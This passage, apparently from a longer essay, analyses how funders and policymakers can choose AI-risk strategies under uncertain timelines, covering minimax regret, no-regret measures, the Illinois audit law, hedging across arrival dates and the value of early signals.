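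For each model, they calculated the path of emissions cuts that would maximise expected welfare if that model were true. They then measured the regret from following each of the 100 paths in each of the 100 models. The path with the smallest worst-case regret cut net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. About 80% of the other paths took longer to reach zero, and 30% didn't reach it until after 2100. Expected peak warming ranged from 1.8 to 2.6°C under the chosen path, depending on the model, and from 1.8 to 5°C across all the paths.

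Rapid cuts won because emitting too much carbon is a worse mistake than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much caused roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. The worst cases came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the losses build up year after year. Cutting too fast wastes money, but the losses are much smaller.

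Rennels and colleagues also designed a path to maximise average welfare, treating all the models as equally likely. It reached zero nearly thirty years later than the regret-based path, which they take as evidence that averaging leads to weaker policy. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the rule, because they designed the averaging path from scratch but chose the regret-based path from the 100 candidates. They also picked the candidate with the smallest *average* regret, and it too reached zero in 2050. This candidate also has the highest average welfare of the 100, because a path's average regret is the average of the best possible welfare in each model, which is the same for every path, minus the path's own average welfare.

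Applying both rules to the same list of candidates gives the same date, so at least part of the thirty-year gap comes from the list. The results differ mainly after 2050, when the minimax-regret path starts removing carbon dioxide from the air decades sooner. The study also assumes that policymakers never learn anything or change course, and it includes little of the uncertainty about what cutting emissions will cost.

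Unequal mistakes matter for the foundation too. The all-round plan wins on regret partly because being unprepared for the early world does about as much harm as being unprepared for the late one. If averting a catastrophe in the early world did twice as much good as in the others, the early column would double to 18, 0 and 10. The all-round plan's largest regret would rise to 8 while the early-focused plan's stayed at 7, so the early-focused plan would win, as it does whenever the early world's weight is above 1.75. People who think being unprepared for early AI would be much worse can therefore use minimax regret to argue for concentrating on it.

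### Which rule suits which AI decision

Expected value is a sensible default for choosing between careers, research projects and ordinary grants whose success depends on AI timelines. Timeline forecasts are poor but not worthless, and a planner can check whether the choice changes across the range of timelines the evidence allows. The other rules add little unless it does. In that case, each plan's largest shortfall from the best plan across the range is a useful second figure, which the planner should recalculate after adding and removing a few plans.

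Minimax regret is more useful to a group that can't agree on probabilities and must justify its decision afterwards, such as a government committee choosing between emergency plans. The members can fix the list of plans in advance, which prevents anyone from changing the result by adding a plan that nobody wants. They also have to agree on which scenarios are plausible enough to include, because one extreme scenario can determine the result.

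A fixed requirement makes most sense when failing to meet it is far worse than only just meeting it. An AI company might refuse to release a model if the chance that it enables a major attack is above 1%. A charity that needs ten trained investigators before it can open an office has good reason to prefer a plan that reliably produces ten to one that averages fifteen but might produce six. The foundation has no such threshold, since removing 4 points of risk is only slightly better than removing 3.9.

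Info-gap fits the company's decision if the company's risk estimate comes from real tests. Suppose one set of safeguards lowers the estimated chance of an attack to 0.2% and a cheaper set lowers it to 0.4%. Both are below the 1% limit, but the better safeguards would still be acceptable if the true chance were five times the estimate, and the cheaper ones only if it were no more than two and a half times the estimate. For the risk of AI takeover decades from now, nobody has an estimate good enough to make such a comparison informative.

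All of these rules also take the payoffs as given, so a rule that doesn't use probabilities can make the result look less speculative than it is.

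## No-regret measures and costly bets in AI policy

People who write AI policy rarely calculate regret, but they often recommend "no-regret" measures, meaning steps they think are worth taking no matter when AI arrives. In *Import AI 405*, a March 2025 issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark wrote that he had so far recommended only such measures and was starting to doubt they were enough. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so some of the stronger measures he considered would restrict his own company.

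### Clark's two lists

Clark listed four no-regret measures: independent organisations that can measure and evaluate AI systems, government tracking of how AI is changing the economy, more investment in chip factories and electricity generation, and better security at the leading AI companies. He thought all four would be very useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. Each either helps institutions notice and handle change or helps companies build and protect better technology.

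But he also worried that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and wrote that his four measures would "almost certainly not" be sufficient in that case. He gave three examples of stronger measures that people might regret if powerful AI came later.

| Measure | Cost if AI comes later |
|---|---|
| Extreme security at AI companies, against both hackers and insiders | Makes life very unpleasant for staff and slows technical progress. Companies may abandon strict security once they find it onerous |
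| Mandatory testing by outsiders before release | Adds friction to development and may cause a backlash like the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill |
| Loud warnings about specific misuses, perhaps with demonstrations | If the harm doesn't happen, the people who gave the warning look foolish and the public takes later warnings less seriously |

Loud warnings also have a cost on any timeline, because describing a misuse may give someone the idea.

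Extreme security and mandatory testing are stronger versions of measures on the no-regret list, so how far a measure goes can determine which list it belongs on. The milder versions also prepare for the stronger ones, since a government can't require independent testing in 2027 if nobody outside the companies knows how to do it.

Clark's sorting also assumes that slower progress is a drawback. Someone who thinks AI is arriving too fast for people to make it safe might add mandatory testing to the no-regret list and take chips and electricity off it. On the earlier figures for a campaign to slow AI down, new chip factories that moved 5 percentage points of probability from the late world to the early one would raise the overall risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. The factories would also do little to help anyone prepare for 2027, because they take years to build.

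### What a no-regret measure displaces

Taken literally, a no-regret measure is the best available option in every scenario, and hardly any policy meets that standard. Most people use the term for a measure that does some good in every scenario, as the foundation's all-round plan does. But the all-round plan is the only one of the three that is not the best choice in any of the three worlds, so the foundation will have a small regret, in the formal sense, whichever world occurs.

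A no-regret measure can be the wrong choice, because the money, staff and political support it uses could have gone to something better. Suppose a state legislature will pass only one AI bill this year. A disclosure bill would be a no-regret measure, lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point in every world. A testing bill would lower it by 4 points in the early world and 1 in the middle world, but raise it by 1 in the late world because of the backlash. If the middle world has a probability of 40%, the testing bill lowers the risk more on average whenever the early world is more than 24% likely. If the early world is 50% likely, the testing bill lowers the risk by an average of 2.3 points, more than twice as much as the disclosure bill.

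This example assumes that passing one bill rules out the other. The disclosure bill would displace much less if it made a testing bill easier to pass a year later, but it would displace the testing bill for longer if legislators decided they had dealt with AI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) came out of a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and company staff at the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants broadly supported no-regret actions, which the Federation defines as steps that improve preparedness, awareness and institutional capacity without requiring confident predictions about AI. This definition does not take into account how much the actions cost.

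The Federation lists six options for the US government. The government could define advanced AI by what it can do and agree on signs that it is getting close, test AI systems itself, rehearse AI emergencies, and exchange information regularly with developers. It could also create a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, and work more closely with allies. The Federation offers these options for discussion, without estimating their costs or ranking them.

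Some no-regret measures would displace little other work. Rehearsing an emergency, for example, might occupy officials for a few days. A coordination centre and a government testing programme are more demanding, and both would need people who understand advanced AI. Participants thought the government already lacked the capacity to respond well to advanced AI, so the two might compete for the same few experts.

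*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), makes a similar case for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI accidents. Jackson expects such accidents to become a normal part of life, much as other complicated technologies have accidents that no safety device can fully prevent. Many of his measures would also be useful for other reasons. For example, better defences against disease would help in a natural epidemic even if nobody ever used AI to make a biological weapon.

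The three lists overlap only partly.

| Purpose | Clark | Federation of American Scientists | Jackson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI systems | Independent evaluators | Government testing, with outside help where appropriate | Private or government assessments of performance |
| Noticing problems | Economic monitoring | Agreed warning signs, reports from developers | Reports from the public, monitoring of AI agents |
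| Security | Leading AI companies | – | Ordinary firms and infrastructure |
| Responding to emergencies | – | Exercises, contingency plans, a coordination centre | Backup systems that don't use AI, exercises, legal power to shut systems down |
| Economic policy | Chips and electricity | – | Help for displaced workers |
| Working with other countries | – | Closer coordination with allies | – |

Jackson argues that resilience could even let a country that loses the race to advanced AI overtake the winner. Suppose AI brings a country benefits of 100 a year and causes accidents costing 102. The country loses 2 a year, but if resilience cuts the cost of accidents by 5%, it gains about 3. If accidents cost only 10 a year, the same 5% cut saves just 0.5.

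Jackson acknowledges that backup systems cost money to maintain. If they cost 1 a year in this example, they bring a net gain of about 4 in the dangerous future and a net loss of 0.5 in the mild one. The country may still be right to pay for them, as people are right to buy fire insurance, but it would regret the expense if accidents turned out to cost little.

He deliberately leaves out the most extreme scenarios, but warns readers that this is no reason to ignore them. Hardly anything on the three lists would stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous system. Most of the measures help people foresee problems or recover from them. They are valuable if AI develops slowly enough for people to learn from accidents, but if the first serious accident is an AI takeover, people may not be able to recover.

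### Illinois and mandatory audits

State lawmakers have since moved towards mandatory testing, Clark's second costly measure, though not as far as he described. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI systems. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, California and New York already had comparable laws, but Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits. The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

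The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers, from January 2028, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check that they do. The auditor assesses whether a company has met its obligations and the quality of its internal controls, not whether a particular model is safe enough to release. The framework must describe how the company uses outside experts to assess risks, and by the time the company releases a model, it must publish a summary that includes how far those experts were involved. A company that barely used them could apparently comply by saying so.

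The law treats security in much the same way. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased models' *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. They can largely choose their own level of protection, so the law doesn't impose the extreme security that Clark thought short timelines might require.

The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The main objection to audits came from TechNet, an association of technology executives, which argued that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits.

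His reply is some evidence that no-regret measures can make costlier ones easier to adopt, because lawmakers were more willing to require audits once they believed competent auditors existed. But testing a model for dangerous abilities takes rarer skills than checking a company's procedures, so the same firms might not be able to do the testing Clark had in mind.

Lawmakers also postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028. The effect of this delay depends heavily on when AI R&D is fully automated. Suppose the benefit of audits is proportional to the number of years they are in force before then. If full automation comes at the start of 2045, the delay cuts the years of audits from 18 to 17, a loss of about 6%. In the middle world, where it comes at the start of 2033 on average, the delay cuts them from 6 to 5, a loss of 17%. If it comes at the end of 2027, the delay removes the entire benefit.

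In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's Senate sponsor, presented the bill as a way to have safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, the most important safeguards will probably come after the breakthrough they are meant to prepare for. A ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does begin in January 2027, but it gives outsiders much less information than an audit would.

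### Whether acting early has become cheaper

Recent events seem to have made it politically easier to regulate AI. In 2025, Clark worried that warnings about misuse would sound alarmist if the harms never came. The following summer, WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quoted Didech, a legislator, as saying that the harms were no longer theoretical. He cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public.

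Illinois's requirements were milder than SB 1047's, and the companies had less reason to resist them, so the contrast between the unanimous House vote and the dispute over SB 1047 doesn't show that mandatory testing has become easy to pass. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher figure is only 0.6% of $500 million, the revenue above which a developer has to pay for audits.

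Clark also described drawbacks other than political difficulty. A law requiring tests before release would still delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, however many legislators supported it. The extra delay might be small for a model like Mythos, which its developer had already chosen to hold back. Extreme security would be as unpleasant for staff as it was in 2025, though they might tolerate it better if they had seen what a theft or an escaped model could do.

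The main change is therefore in which measures a government can get a legislature to pass. This helps most with dangers that people have already seen, such as cyberattacks. Legislators have no comparable example of an AI takeover, and by the time they had one, it would be too late to act.

### The credibility of *AI 2027*

Clark's third costly measure was loud public warnings, and the best example so far is *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when he and his co-authors started writing the scenario. When they published it in 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. A co-author later explained that changing the year would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft, and that the others still considered 2027 plausible.

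Many news outlets reported the scenario as a firm prediction. Ord expects some people to dismiss the scenario's authors, and perhaps everyone else who worries about AI, if 2027 ends without anything dramatic. Another reader thought a later date would have kept the scenario relevant for longer. Someone replied that leading figures in AI should warn people about a serious risk that might arrive early, even if the chance of that is below 50%.

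When a warning doesn't come true, the forecaster should lose more credibility if he gave the event a high probability. Suppose a minister thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or alarmist. When an alarmist predicts something, it happens only 5% of the time, whatever probability he gives. If the forecaster says an event has a 25% chance and it doesn't happen, the minister's confidence that he is reliable should fall only from 50% to 44%. If he says the chance is 90% and it doesn't happen, her confidence should fall to about 10%.

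*AI 2027* states its uncertainty openly, so a careful reader would have little reason to distrust it if 2027 passed quietly. However, a minister who knows only the title may react as if the paper had given that date a 90% probability. People who give loud warnings should therefore expect the public to judge them on a simpler and more confident claim than the one they made.

The group's later forecasts have moved in both directions. By the start of 2026 they had moved late enough that the date in the scenario's title looked much too early, but the group's November forecast again points to a breakthrough in 2027. The title now looks more reasonable, mainly because the group has changed its mind. If 2027 ends without that breakthrough, the group will find it harder to say that the date was only an illustration, because it is now the group's actual forecast.

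### Which mistake is easier to undo

If AI arrives late, people can reverse some early preparations more easily than others. A company can relax its security rules fairly quickly, but it may not get back the months of progress it lost or the staff who left. People who have worked at an emergency pace for two years may be too tired to continue when the emergency doesn't come. Lost credibility is even harder to repair, because people who hear a second warning will remember that the first was premature.

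A law can stay in force long after the technology it was written for has changed, although legislators can amend laws they passed hastily. The Illinois law applies only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing. The National Law Review predicts that this threshold will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, even if their models are no longer among the most advanced. The law makes revision somewhat easier by requiring a state agency to report every year from 2029 and recommend any changes it thinks necessary. It also lets the agency designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, which could reduce duplication if Congress acts.

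Preparing a little for every future carries a different risk. In the early world, the foundation's all-round plan removes 4 points less risk than the early-focused plan. If that world is the real one, the shortfall could allow an AI takeover that the early-focused plan would have prevented, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Lesser failures are easier to recover from. For instance, a city could restore its water supply sooner after a cyberattack if it had kept manual controls, as Jackson recommends.

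A false alarm about early AI and a failure to prepare for it should both be measured by how much they change the risk of catastrophe. People can recover from the embarrassment of a false alarm but not from extinction, which seems to favor preparing early. However, the loss of credibility after a false alarm can also lead to a catastrophe that nobody can undo. If governments stop listening after a false alarm in 2028, they may ignore a correct warning in 2034.

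Suppose a public campaign would lower that risk by 2 percentage points in the early world but raise it by 1 point if AI came later, because fewer people would trust the campaigners. The campaign is worthwhile only if the early world is more than one-third likely. If the campaigners could repair half of the damage before AI arrived, the threshold would fall to 20%. If the early world is 25% likely, the choice depends on whether they can rebuild trust in time.

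Campaigners whose predictions seemed to have failed would have the most time to recover their credibility if AI arrived in the 2040s. They would have much less if it arrived in 2030, only a year or two after the public had decided they were wrong. A loud warning is therefore most dangerous when AI comes slightly later than predicted, and campaigners can reduce that danger by saying from the start how likely they think the later dates are.

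## Hedging and dividing the work among people

The foundation has had to pick a single plan so far, but most funders can divide their money, and people who work on AI risk can divide the work. A set of plans can perform acceptably across many futures even if no single plan does. A community can therefore prepare for every arrival date even if each member prepares for only one.

### Mixing the foundation's plans

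Suppose the risk a plan removes is proportional to its funding, so half the money removes half as much risk. The table compares the all-round plan with two ways of dividing the money.

| Division of the money | Early world | Middle world | Late world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the all-round plan | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1/8 early-focused, 7/8 all-round | 5.5 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 9/16 early-focused, 7/16 late-focused | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

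Moving one eighth of the money from the all-round plan to the early-focused one lowers the largest regret from 4 to 3.5, the lowest possible with any split. The last row uses only the specialised plans. Their largest regrets are 7 and 9 when the foundation funds only one of them, but combining them gives a slightly lower largest regret than the all-round plan.

Mixing can lower expected value, though. With proportional returns, a mixture's expected value is the weighted average of its parts' expected values, so it can't be higher than that of the best part. A planner who cared only about expected value would therefore have no reason to mix. With probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35, the mixture in the second row scores 4.5, compared with 4.6 for the all-round plan and 4.8 for the late-focused one.

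### Diminishing returns and minimum scale

Returns usually diminish, because a programme hires its best applicants and runs its most useful tests first. Suppose a plan's effect grows with the square root of its budget, so that half the money achieves 71% as much. If the foundation splits its money equally between the early-focused and late-focused plans, and their effects add up, it removes 6.4, 5.7 and 6.4 points in the three worlds, more than the all-round plan removes in any of them. With probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35, the equal split has an expected value of 6.1 points, against 4.8 for the best single plan. But on the rough version of Ord's forecast (0.10, 0.35 and 0.55), the late-focused plan scores 6.15, very slightly more than the equal split's 6.12.

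Even if returns diminish more slowly than that, the equal split beats the all-round plan in every world as long as half the money buys more than 5/9 (about 56%) of a plan's full effect. The advantage shrinks if the plans overlap, because one project may prevent accidents that the other would have prevented anyway.

Many projects also have a minimum size. A training programme needs teachers and a curriculum before it can produce any graduates. If one eighth of the foundation's budget is too little to hire an early-focused team, that money achieves nothing. The remaining seven eighths then removes 4.4, 3.5 and 4.4 points, and the largest regret rises to 4.6, which is worse than not mixing.

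The minimum applies to the project rather than the donor, so the foundation could avoid the problem by adding its eighth to a team that others already fund. An organisation with ten staff has less room to divide its work. A field of a thousand people can run dozens of projects of a workable size, so it has much more to gain from spreading its work.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should have a wide distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, rather than short or long timelines. Well-informed people from different fields disagree by decades, and no single person is in a good position to judge all their evidence. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that equally capable people are very unlikely to be right. Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

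Many forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later ones. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

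Disagreement among forecasters is a stronger reason to avoid narrow forecasts than to adopt Ord's particular range. How far a planner should widen her forecast depends on whose views she counts. Some of the forecasts Ord cites also date from 2023. Greenblatt says taking other people's views into account makes his distribution a bit wider and its median later, but also raises his probability of very early arrival. He doesn't think this changes his conclusions much.

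The late-focused plan is still the best single choice under the rough version of Ord's forecast, so a wide forecast doesn't by itself favour a moderate plan. But the wider the forecast, the more likely a field with only one specialised plan has prepared for the wrong date.

Ord expects government ministers to misuse the uncertainty by choosing whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Other officials may wait for the uncertainty to resolve, but Ord thinks it probably won't until the events are already happening, when only crude responses will be possible.

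### Hedging and betting

Ord uses "hedging" against early AI to mean giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. A hedge limits the damage if AI comes early, while someone who bets on early AI gives up most of what they could achieve if it comes late. He worries that professionals in the field have moved from hedging to betting, though he admits he doesn't know everything they are doing.

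Counting the people who work on each date isn't enough to tell whether a field is betting on early AI or only doing its work in a sensible order. In the earlier toy case, where researchers could postpone work on the later of two dates, the best share for the early date was twice its probability because both periods lasted ten years. If the early date is two years away and the later one is ten years away, the same reasoning makes the best share five times the probability. Even with Ord's figure of about 10% for the early world, about half of today's researchers should then work on it.

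That defence fails for work that can't be postponed, which is the work Ord worries about. Someone who gives up founding a research field or starting a government career can't recover the lost years, so Ord's warning applies much more to them than to a safety researcher who tests current models and can move on to later ones.

Michael Dickens, the commenter who thought that research on problems other than alignment neglects the chance of early AI, wrote *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research* (2025). The problems he lists include misuse, the welfare of AI systems, permanent mass unemployment and the gradual loss of human influence. Most research agendas on these problems propose exploring some questions and funding more people to explore them. Dickens thinks this won't solve the problems if transformative AI arrives within a decade, and he had seen almost no reports on how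 to solve them on short timelines. The best answer he knows is to pause AI, and he thinks the field does too much alignment work compared with work to gain time.

Ord and Dickens could both be right, because a field can divide its effort evenly between early and late arrival dates and still prepare for each problem at only one of them. For example, it might put half its effort into aligning the models of 2027 and half into the welfare of the AI systems of 2045. If AI arrives in 2027, nobody will know how to treat it, and if it arrives in 2045, nobody will have worked on aligning the systems of that time. To cover both dates, the field needs some work on each problem for each date, or a measure that gains time for several problems at once. A pause would do that, but campaigning for one does little for AI welfare if governments refuse.

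### Same beliefs, different plans

Because leverage depends on who is acting, people who agree on the probabilities should often specialise in different futures. Suppose a government official could do 12 units of good through early-focused work if AI comes early, while a school student could do only 1. Either could do 3 units through late-focused work if AI comes later. If p is the probability that AI comes early, the official should choose early-focused work when 12p is greater than 3(1 − p), or p is above 20%. The student should choose it only when p is above 75%. If they agree that p is somewhere between 20% and 75%, the official should do early-focused work and the student should do late-focused work.

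Which timelines a person should plan for depends on their subject as well as their position. Work on a company's internal policies can matter within months, and work on US government policy is useful on almost any timeline. Work on Chinese domestic policy matters more if AI takes longer to develop, so a specialist in it has a reason to plan for later dates even if her own median forecast is early.

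In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord recommended specialisation of this kind. He thinks governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible period, but individuals needn't hedge against all of them. People well placed to achieve something now should keep working on it. Those with a rare chance to build an institution, or to rise to an influential position over a decade, shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

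Some people will therefore turn out to have prepared for the wrong date. Ord thinks people avoid long projects partly because they imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of work obsolete, but that feeling wouldn't mean they had chosen badly. If everyone avoided it by joining the foundation's all-round plan, together they would remove 5, 4 and 5 points of risk. With the diminishing returns assumed earlier, they could remove 6.4, 5.7 and 6.4 by splitting into two specialised groups. A community that wants to limit its regret should calculate that regret for all its plans together.

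### The next person and the whole portfolio

A single researcher can usually take everyone else's work as given and ask where one more person would do the most good. Suppose a field of 1,000 people should ideally have 400 working on early arrival and 600 on late arrival, but has 300 and 700. On Cotton-Barratt's assumption about returns, the value of the next person is proportional to 0.4/300 for early work and 0.6/700 for late work. The next person is therefore worth about 1.6 times as much in early work, and a newcomer should choose it even though the ideal split has more people working on late arrival.

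If 300 of the people on late work read the same advice and switch, the field has 600 people on early work and 400 on late work. One more person on late work is then 2.25 times as valuable as one more on early work. Anyone whose decisions move many people or a lot of money, such as a large funder or a careers adviser, therefore has to consider how the whole field divides its work. Greenblatt's advice that most people should focus on short timelines would be easier to assess with an estimate of how many already do.

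Small donors also have to consider how larger ones will react. If a large funder withdraws from an early-focused project because a small donor has covered its costs, the small donor has in effect paid for whatever the large funder supports instead.

A project's lack of funding can be hard to interpret for a similar reason. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving said that good organisations can still be short of money, sometimes because extra spending would do less good than Coefficient Giving currently requires, and sometimes because nobody there has had time to investigate. A donor looking for neglected late-world projects needs to know which explanation applies, since the first is a reason for caution and the second may be an opportunity.

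### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long had a policy of dividing its money between causes. Its co-founder Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Worldview Diversification* that many comparisons between grants depend on questions nobody can settle. For example, some people think chickens have almost no moral significance compared with humans, while others think they matter at least 1 to 10% as much. He uses *worldview* to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, and *worldview diversification* to mean putting substantial resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

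Open Philanthropy argued that diversification can maximise expected value under some basic assumptions. Making returns less variable, which is why investors diversify, wasn't its main reason. It aimed to be risk neutral, because a funder that fails to do any good faces no special consequence comparable to bankruptcy. It also thought that people with different values would probably agree to divide the money if they didn't know whose values would control it. Staff who learn to work in many causes also make it easier to change direction later.

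The arguments about expected value and staff also apply to AI timelines. Because returns diminish, splitting the money can raise expected value even under a single forecast, as the foundation's equal split did with probabilities of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35. The argument about agreement applies less well, because disagreements about chickens may reflect lasting differences in values, whereas people with different timelines disagree about a fact that will eventually be known.

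Dividing money between causes also doesn't guarantee a hedge across AI timelines. If a funder's health, animal and AI programmes all depend on slow projects, AGI arriving early could disrupt all of them at once. One grantmaker who funds alternatives to meat argued that funders outside catastrophic risk aren't preparing enough for AGI, and was about 70% confident in some version of that claim.

### Where the money and effort go

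Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, compared with $168 million in 2024. In 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion to this work, including $352 million in August. It was also increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare.

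Coefficient Giving both specialises and hedges across timelines. Claire Zabel leads a team that, according to the organisation's profile of her, looks for new projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon. The other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across arrival dates. The organisation gives no breakdown of spending by timeline, and many grants would be hard to classify. For instance, it took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million towards an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, but the institute could take years to produce results.

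The growth in spending may have made early worlds less neglected. Levin adapted his multipliers from a survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, when its AI safety commitments were about a sixth of what it expected for 2026. On Cotton-Barratt's assumption, if the money available for early worlds had grown sixfold and the money for later worlds hadn't grown, the early bonus for an extra dollar would have fallen to a sixth of its previous size. Both amounts have probably grown, so the bonus is likely to have fallen much less. It should also have fallen less for skilled work than for money, since Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its own growth.

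Nobody appears to have published figures on how AI safety workers or money are divided among timelines, so Ord's worry about the field's balance and Levin's milder view in Multiplier are both guesses.

The closest thing to a survey on this question comes from a February 2026 meeting of leaders in the field, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance by 2030. The group leaned slightly towards spending less on AI takeover, but those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. This fits the idea that people with short timelines see takeover as the more urgent danger.

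The survey asked what the field should fund rather than what it funds now, and it divided the work by problem instead of by date. A critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views and circulated memos in favour of some priorities. He suspected that some respondents had voted to expand everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget and so had to make cuts. An organiser accepted that the memos might have had some influence, but thought many people already held their views. A more useful survey would ask organisations how their staff divide their time among projects that would produce benefits by 2028, by 2036 and later.

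### When everyone copies the same forecast

Specialisation protects a field only if its members don't all specialise in the same future. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that most people who quote AI timelines haven't worked them out themselves. If they treat one another's dates as independent evidence, they may become far too confident in views that all come from the same ten or so people.

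In a follow-up survey, 91 readers of two online forums named the people whose timelines they relied on. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Anyone could respond, and some may have overstated their independence. Even so, an error in Cotra's forecast could have misled many people at once, including some who had never read it.

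The danger can grow when people decide one after another. A commenter on Clarke's post cited laboratory experiments by Anderson and Holt (1998). In some of them, misleading early evidence led to a series of wrong decisions that continued despite better evidence later.

Suppose five organisations each prepare for the world they forecast as most likely, and each forecast has a 30% chance of being wrong. If they all use the same forecast, there is a 30% chance that nobody is prepared. If their errors are independent, that chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. On average, 3.5 organisations prepare for the right world in both cases, so sharing a forecast would do no harm if the benefit were proportional to the number prepared. But if the benefit grows with the square root of that number, independent forecasts produce about 18% more benefit on average.

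Real forecasts fall between these cases because forecasters share evidence. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all brought their dates forward in November 2026 after a single estimate from METR, and Mowshowitz responded to the same estimate. They may well be right to take the estimate seriously, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if each had reached a similar date from different data.

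A dominant funder can create the same problem even if researchers disagree, because they tend to propose work the funder will pay for. Coefficient Giving's staff said that some groups were looking for other funders but other money was scarcer. If Coefficient Giving's view of timelines is wrong, much of the field could have prepared for the wrong timelines, including people who never shared that view.

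Planners can avoid this without inventing disagreements. Five organisations that all give the early world a 30% chance can agree that two of them will prepare for it and three for later worlds. Clarke likewise thought that groups should do serious work based on different assumptions about timelines. An organisation that prepares for 2045 can still believe that AI will probably arrive sooner, as long as its funders judge it by how well it prepares for 2045.

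## Keeping options open and changing plan on a signal

A field can cover several arrival dates by having different people prepare for each, and a single planner can cover them by changing its plan over time. The foundation can fund urgent work now, hold back the rest of its money, and write down in advance which *signposts*, or observable events, would make it change plan. With good signposts, it could get much of the leverage of a specialised plan without first guessing which world it is in.

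### The value of information

If the three worlds are equally likely, the foundation's best fixed plan is the all-round one, which removes 4.67 points of risk on average. If it knew the true world before spending anything, it would fund the early-focused plan in the early world and the late-focused plan in the other two. It would then remove 9, 5 or 8 points, depending on the world, for an average of 7.33. The difference of 2.67 points is the *value of information*, the most that a perfect forecast could add.

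All of this gain comes from knowing whether AI R&D will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Once the foundation knows it won't be, the late-focused plan is best whether automation comes in 2032 or 2045.

A signal is worth much less if it arrives after the early world has begun, because the companies will have made many of their decisions and the foundation will have little time to hire anyone. Suppose the foundation holds all its money until the signal comes. The table shows how the value falls as less of the early-focused plan's effect remains achievable, assuming waiting does not reduce what the foundation can achieve in the other two worlds.

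| Share of early-focused effect still achievable | Points removed in early world | Average over three worlds | Gain over all-round plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 7.33 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 5.83 | 1.17 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 5.08 | 0.42 |
| 11% | 1 | 4.67 | 0 |

Real signals are also sometimes wrong. Suppose a signal appears in 80% of early worlds and, as a false alarm, in 20% of the others. If it comes before the foundation spends anything, it adds 1.47 points. If it comes so late that every plan has lost half its effect in the early world, it adds only 0.27 points, a tenth of what a perfect and timely signal would add.

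The foundation can make a late signal more useful by preparing to act on it. It could keep a list of experienced researchers willing to start at short notice and agree terms with AI companies in advance. If these preparations raised the achievable share from 25% to 50%, they would be worth up to about 13% of the budget.

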